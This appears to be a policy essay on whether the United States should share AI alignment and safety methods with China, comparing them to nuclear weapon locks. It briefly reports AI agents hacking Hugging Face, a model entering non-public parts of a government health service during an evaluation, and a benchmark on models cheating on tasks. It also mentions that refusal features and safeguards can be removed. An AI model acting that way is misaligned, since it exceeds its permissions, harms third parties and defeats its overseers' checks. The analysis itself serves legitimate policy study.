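The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it scores them a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead for the first answer means about 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

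The gain in usefulness was large. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people chose the trained one about 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so the training partly brought out abilities the model already had. A company or an army that wants a useful assistant would still benefit from the training. Bucknall and colleagues use this method as their example of a capability externality.

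In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked whether models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests. For two common tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlations with capability were 79 and 62 per cent. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the preference tests looked much like more capability tests. These results show that people like the answers of capable models, but they don't show that training on preferences makes a model capable. OpenAI's comparison is better evidence for that, because OpenAI tested a model before and after the training.

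Other safety work is less tied to capability. In the same study, more capable models did worse on measures of weaponisation risk, so a developer can't improve those scores just by making a model more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests judging each technique by how much it improves safety compared with capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely, but this is the right comparison to attempt.

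Locks also had military value, and American generals came to accept them partly because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front line. Both locks and AI alignment methods can therefore make a technology more useful, but alignment methods do so to a much greater degree because they can turn a word predictor into a working assistant.

### A lock controls the user, while alignment controls the behaviour

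A coded lock limits who can arm a nuclear weapon, whereas alignment concerns what an AI system does after an authorised person has switched it on. A well-aligned model might still plan an attack if its owner wanted one, and would probably do so more reliably than a badly aligned model. Helping a rival state with alignment can therefore give that state firmer control over a system it may use against the helper.

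Strong links and sensing devices are more comparable to AI alignment methods than locks are, because they stop a weapon from going off when nobody intended it to. American and Russian engineers discussed the principles of warhead safety in the 1990s, after they had come to know each other through joint physics work and tests. The nuclear precedent for alignment is therefore the slow work of the weapons laboratories rather than the 1962 speech.

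The best argument for sharing alignment methods anyway is that some failures would hurt everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. It adds that even research by a single country could make every country's practices safer.

Rival states have less shared interest in preventing smaller AI failures. A government might be pleased if an enemy's targeting software failed in wartime. Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, asked Ding, who developed the theory of nuclear safety transfers, whether AI failures would be as obvious as a nuclear detonation. Ding gave the example of a military drone that enters contested waters by accident or after being hacked. Neither government would want that, since the other might take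 it for a deliberate move. But many failures would stay inside one country, giving a rival little selfish reason to help.

### Locks could be tested, but alignment is still unreliable

An engineer can test a lock against a short list of requirements: the right code must open it, a wrong one must not, and someone with tools must fail to get around it within a certain time. Developers cannot yet test alignment in this way, and events in 2026 showed that it is still unreliable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached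 individual patients' records.

*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, September 2026) describes a new benchmark for how often models cheat on tasks. Developers would presumably have trained models not to cheat if they knew how. According to Sheehan, leading AI scientists in the US and China don't know how to ensure that AI stays safe as it becomes more powerful.

More testing gives only limited assurance. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean trials, that limit is 1 in 1,000, so a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but people who want to misuse a model look for requests that no tester has tried.

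Weapon engineers cut the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million by combining two independent switches. This method doesn't carry over easily to AI, because two safeguards trained on similar data may well fail on the same request.

An imperfect method can still be worth sharing. The first locks could not keep out a skilled person with tools, and new emergency instructions did not fix the design faults of Soviet reactors, but both were useful. The recipient may trust the method too much, however, as American engineers once trusted that a fire would leave harmless open circuits in a warhead. To prevent this, the giver would have to explain how the method fails, and those failures may also affect the giver's own models.

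In 1962 the Americans had a lock and described it. Neither the United States nor China has a finished AI alignment method still, so both could learn from an exchange. Sheehan points out that the next breakthrough in testing or safety may just as well come from China.

### Companies hold much of the knowledge, and much is already public

The American and Russian weapons scientists all worked for state laboratories. When an under secretary of energy told Siegfried Hecker to go ahead in 1994, Hecker could sign contracts in Russia within months. An American official who wants to share an AI safety method today may find that it belongs to a company, which must consider its investors and competitors. Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that private companies were a key element missing from the proposed US–China alert system.

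Companies find this kind of cooperation hard even within the United States. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that leading developers could reduce risk more by coordinating, which would also give each a stake in the others' safety. Yet in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models.

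American companies also have a particular reason to be wary of Chinese ones. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless. The accusation makes a voluntary exchange harder to propose, whether or not it is true. If it is true, Chinese developers have been learning from American models without such an exchange.

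Much safety knowledge is already public, however. Chinese engineers can read the basic ideas in published papers, and they often write such papers themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that American and Chinese experts already share a general understanding of the harmful uses of AI and of reasonable countermeasures, including alignment techniques. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

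So an official exchange would add most by sharing unpublished knowledge, such as a company's failed experiments or a government's tests for dangerous abilities. Governments can decide to share their own tests. To share what companies know, they would need the companies' consent or would have to rely on scientists who already talk to each other. Ding told Wang that both countries should build up those scientific contacts now, so that they are in place if the two get a chance to work together on very powerful AI.

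### Software is cheap to copy and hard to check

American auditors could count the railcars and containers that the United States sent to Russia. An AI safety method is usually a document or code, which the recipient can send to every laboratory in its country within a day and can also pass to other states. Russia promised not to transfer American equipment to other states without written consent, but nobody could enforce such a promise for software.

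It is also hard to confirm that the recipient uses the method. A developer might run a safety test, ignore the result and release the model anyway. To find out, an outsider would need access to the developer's records, and perhaps to the model itself.

This matters less if the giver doesn't need proof, and Kennedy's officials didn't need it when they described the lock. Sharing software also avoids some of the problems with Cooperative Threat Reduction, since there is no unused factory to guard and the help frees little money for weapons.

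For some AI systems, outside checks may be easier than they were in Pakistan. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so American testers can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. But a user can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and military systems will stay closed to foreign testers.

### A safer model may be released sooner

RAND argued that the readiness objection applies to AI too. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers can use advances in safety to make a system more suitable for deployment. Training with human feedback made chatbots more suitable for deployment, because few people would have wanted one that answered questions with more questions.

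If "25 percent safer" in Sheehan's example means a quarter fewer serious failures for the same amount of use, total failures still fall as long as use grows by less than a third (1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.33).

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a model that compares a developer's capability frontier, the most capable system it has developed or deployed so far, with its safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely. The developer is safe only while its safety range is above the frontier.

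Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer's frontier is at 110 and its safety range is at 100. A shared method raises the range to 115. If the developer was going to reach 120 anyway, the method cuts the shortfall from 20 points to 5. But if it would have stopped at 110, and having the method leads it to continue to 130, the shortfall grows from 10 to 15.

Commercial developers probably fit the first case, because Harjani expects companies on both sides to keep trying to gain an advantage. Military systems may fit the second.

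### Which methods resemble the lock?

An early PAL was easy to share with little risk because it added no explosive power, a general description was enough, and that description revealed little about American warheads. A late PAL adds no explosive power either, but sharing it exposes secrets. The table applies the same three tests to five AI safety methods. The ratings are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

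| Method | Does it add capability? | Is the idea enough? | Does sharing expose weaknesses? | Closest lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Yes, often a lot | Mostly, and it is already public | Little, unless developers share data and failures | Neither |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | No, it takes tools and practice | Yes, for a model in use | Late PAL |
| Tests for dangerous biological knowledge | Little directly, but they set a target | No, the questions matter most | Yes | Late PAL |
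| Protection of model weights | No | For general standards, largely | Only in the details | Early PAL for standards, late PAL for details |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | The form does not, but each report may | Neither |

Human-feedback training resembles the early lock in that other developers needed only a published description to use it. But it can also make a model so much more capable that it doesn't count as a lock. Governments can no longer decide whether to withhold the method, because OpenAI published it in 2022.

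Interpretability means studying a model's internal calculations to find out why it gives a particular answer. Bucknall and colleagues did not include it in the four areas they assessed, so the rating here is more tentative. Researchers learn much of it through practice, which makes it tacit knowledge in Ding's sense. Explaining which internal features make an American model refuse a dangerous request would also show how to switch the refusal off. American and Chinese scientists could avoid this by practising together on a model that anyone can download, much as the American and Russian laboratories tested each other's monitors without a real warhead.

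A test for dangerous biological knowledge in an AI model can be a set of expert questions, or a trial comparing volunteers who use the model with volunteers who don't. The general idea is widely known, but it is more valuable to know which questions separate harmless textbook knowledge from real help with a weapon. A list of those questions could guide someone who wants to build a weapon, and the results would also reveal what the tester's own models can do.

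*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists certain "risk evaluations" among the areas where competitors could gain from cooperating, but it cites Bucknall and colleagues, who rated evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. These positions are consistent only if "certain" excludes tests like these. Early experiments suggest that a tester can run an evaluation while keeping its questions private, which may avoid the problem. Otherwise, the two sides could keep to broader approaches to testing, as Sheehan suggests.

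Incident reporting adds no capability, and only the reports themselves are sensitive. A report on the Hugging Face hack would have revealed something to Beijing about the weaknesses of OpenAI's agents and of the platform they broke into. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to share less in the talks.

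Starting an incident channel does not take much trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. But the channel is a hotline, so unlike a lock, it works only if someone answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

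Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them is much like putting locks and guards on a warhead, and it does not make the model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think a developer's specific security measures must stay secret, but that joint standards are possible. These could cover encryption for very large files, tamper-resistant hardware to hold the keys, and ways for a third party to confirm that protection is adequate without seeing the weights. Countries that distrust each other have already worked together on general standards for encryption while keeping their own systems private.

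A general standard for guarding weights is therefore the closest of the five to an early PAL, and American officials could describe it in a public speech. It would not protect the many Chinese models that anyone can already download. It might also hinder American spying, an objection that US intelligence agencies would surely raise. Because the standard is a security measure rather than an alignment method, it would help prevent the theft of a dangerous model but would not stop the model from misbehaving for its owner.
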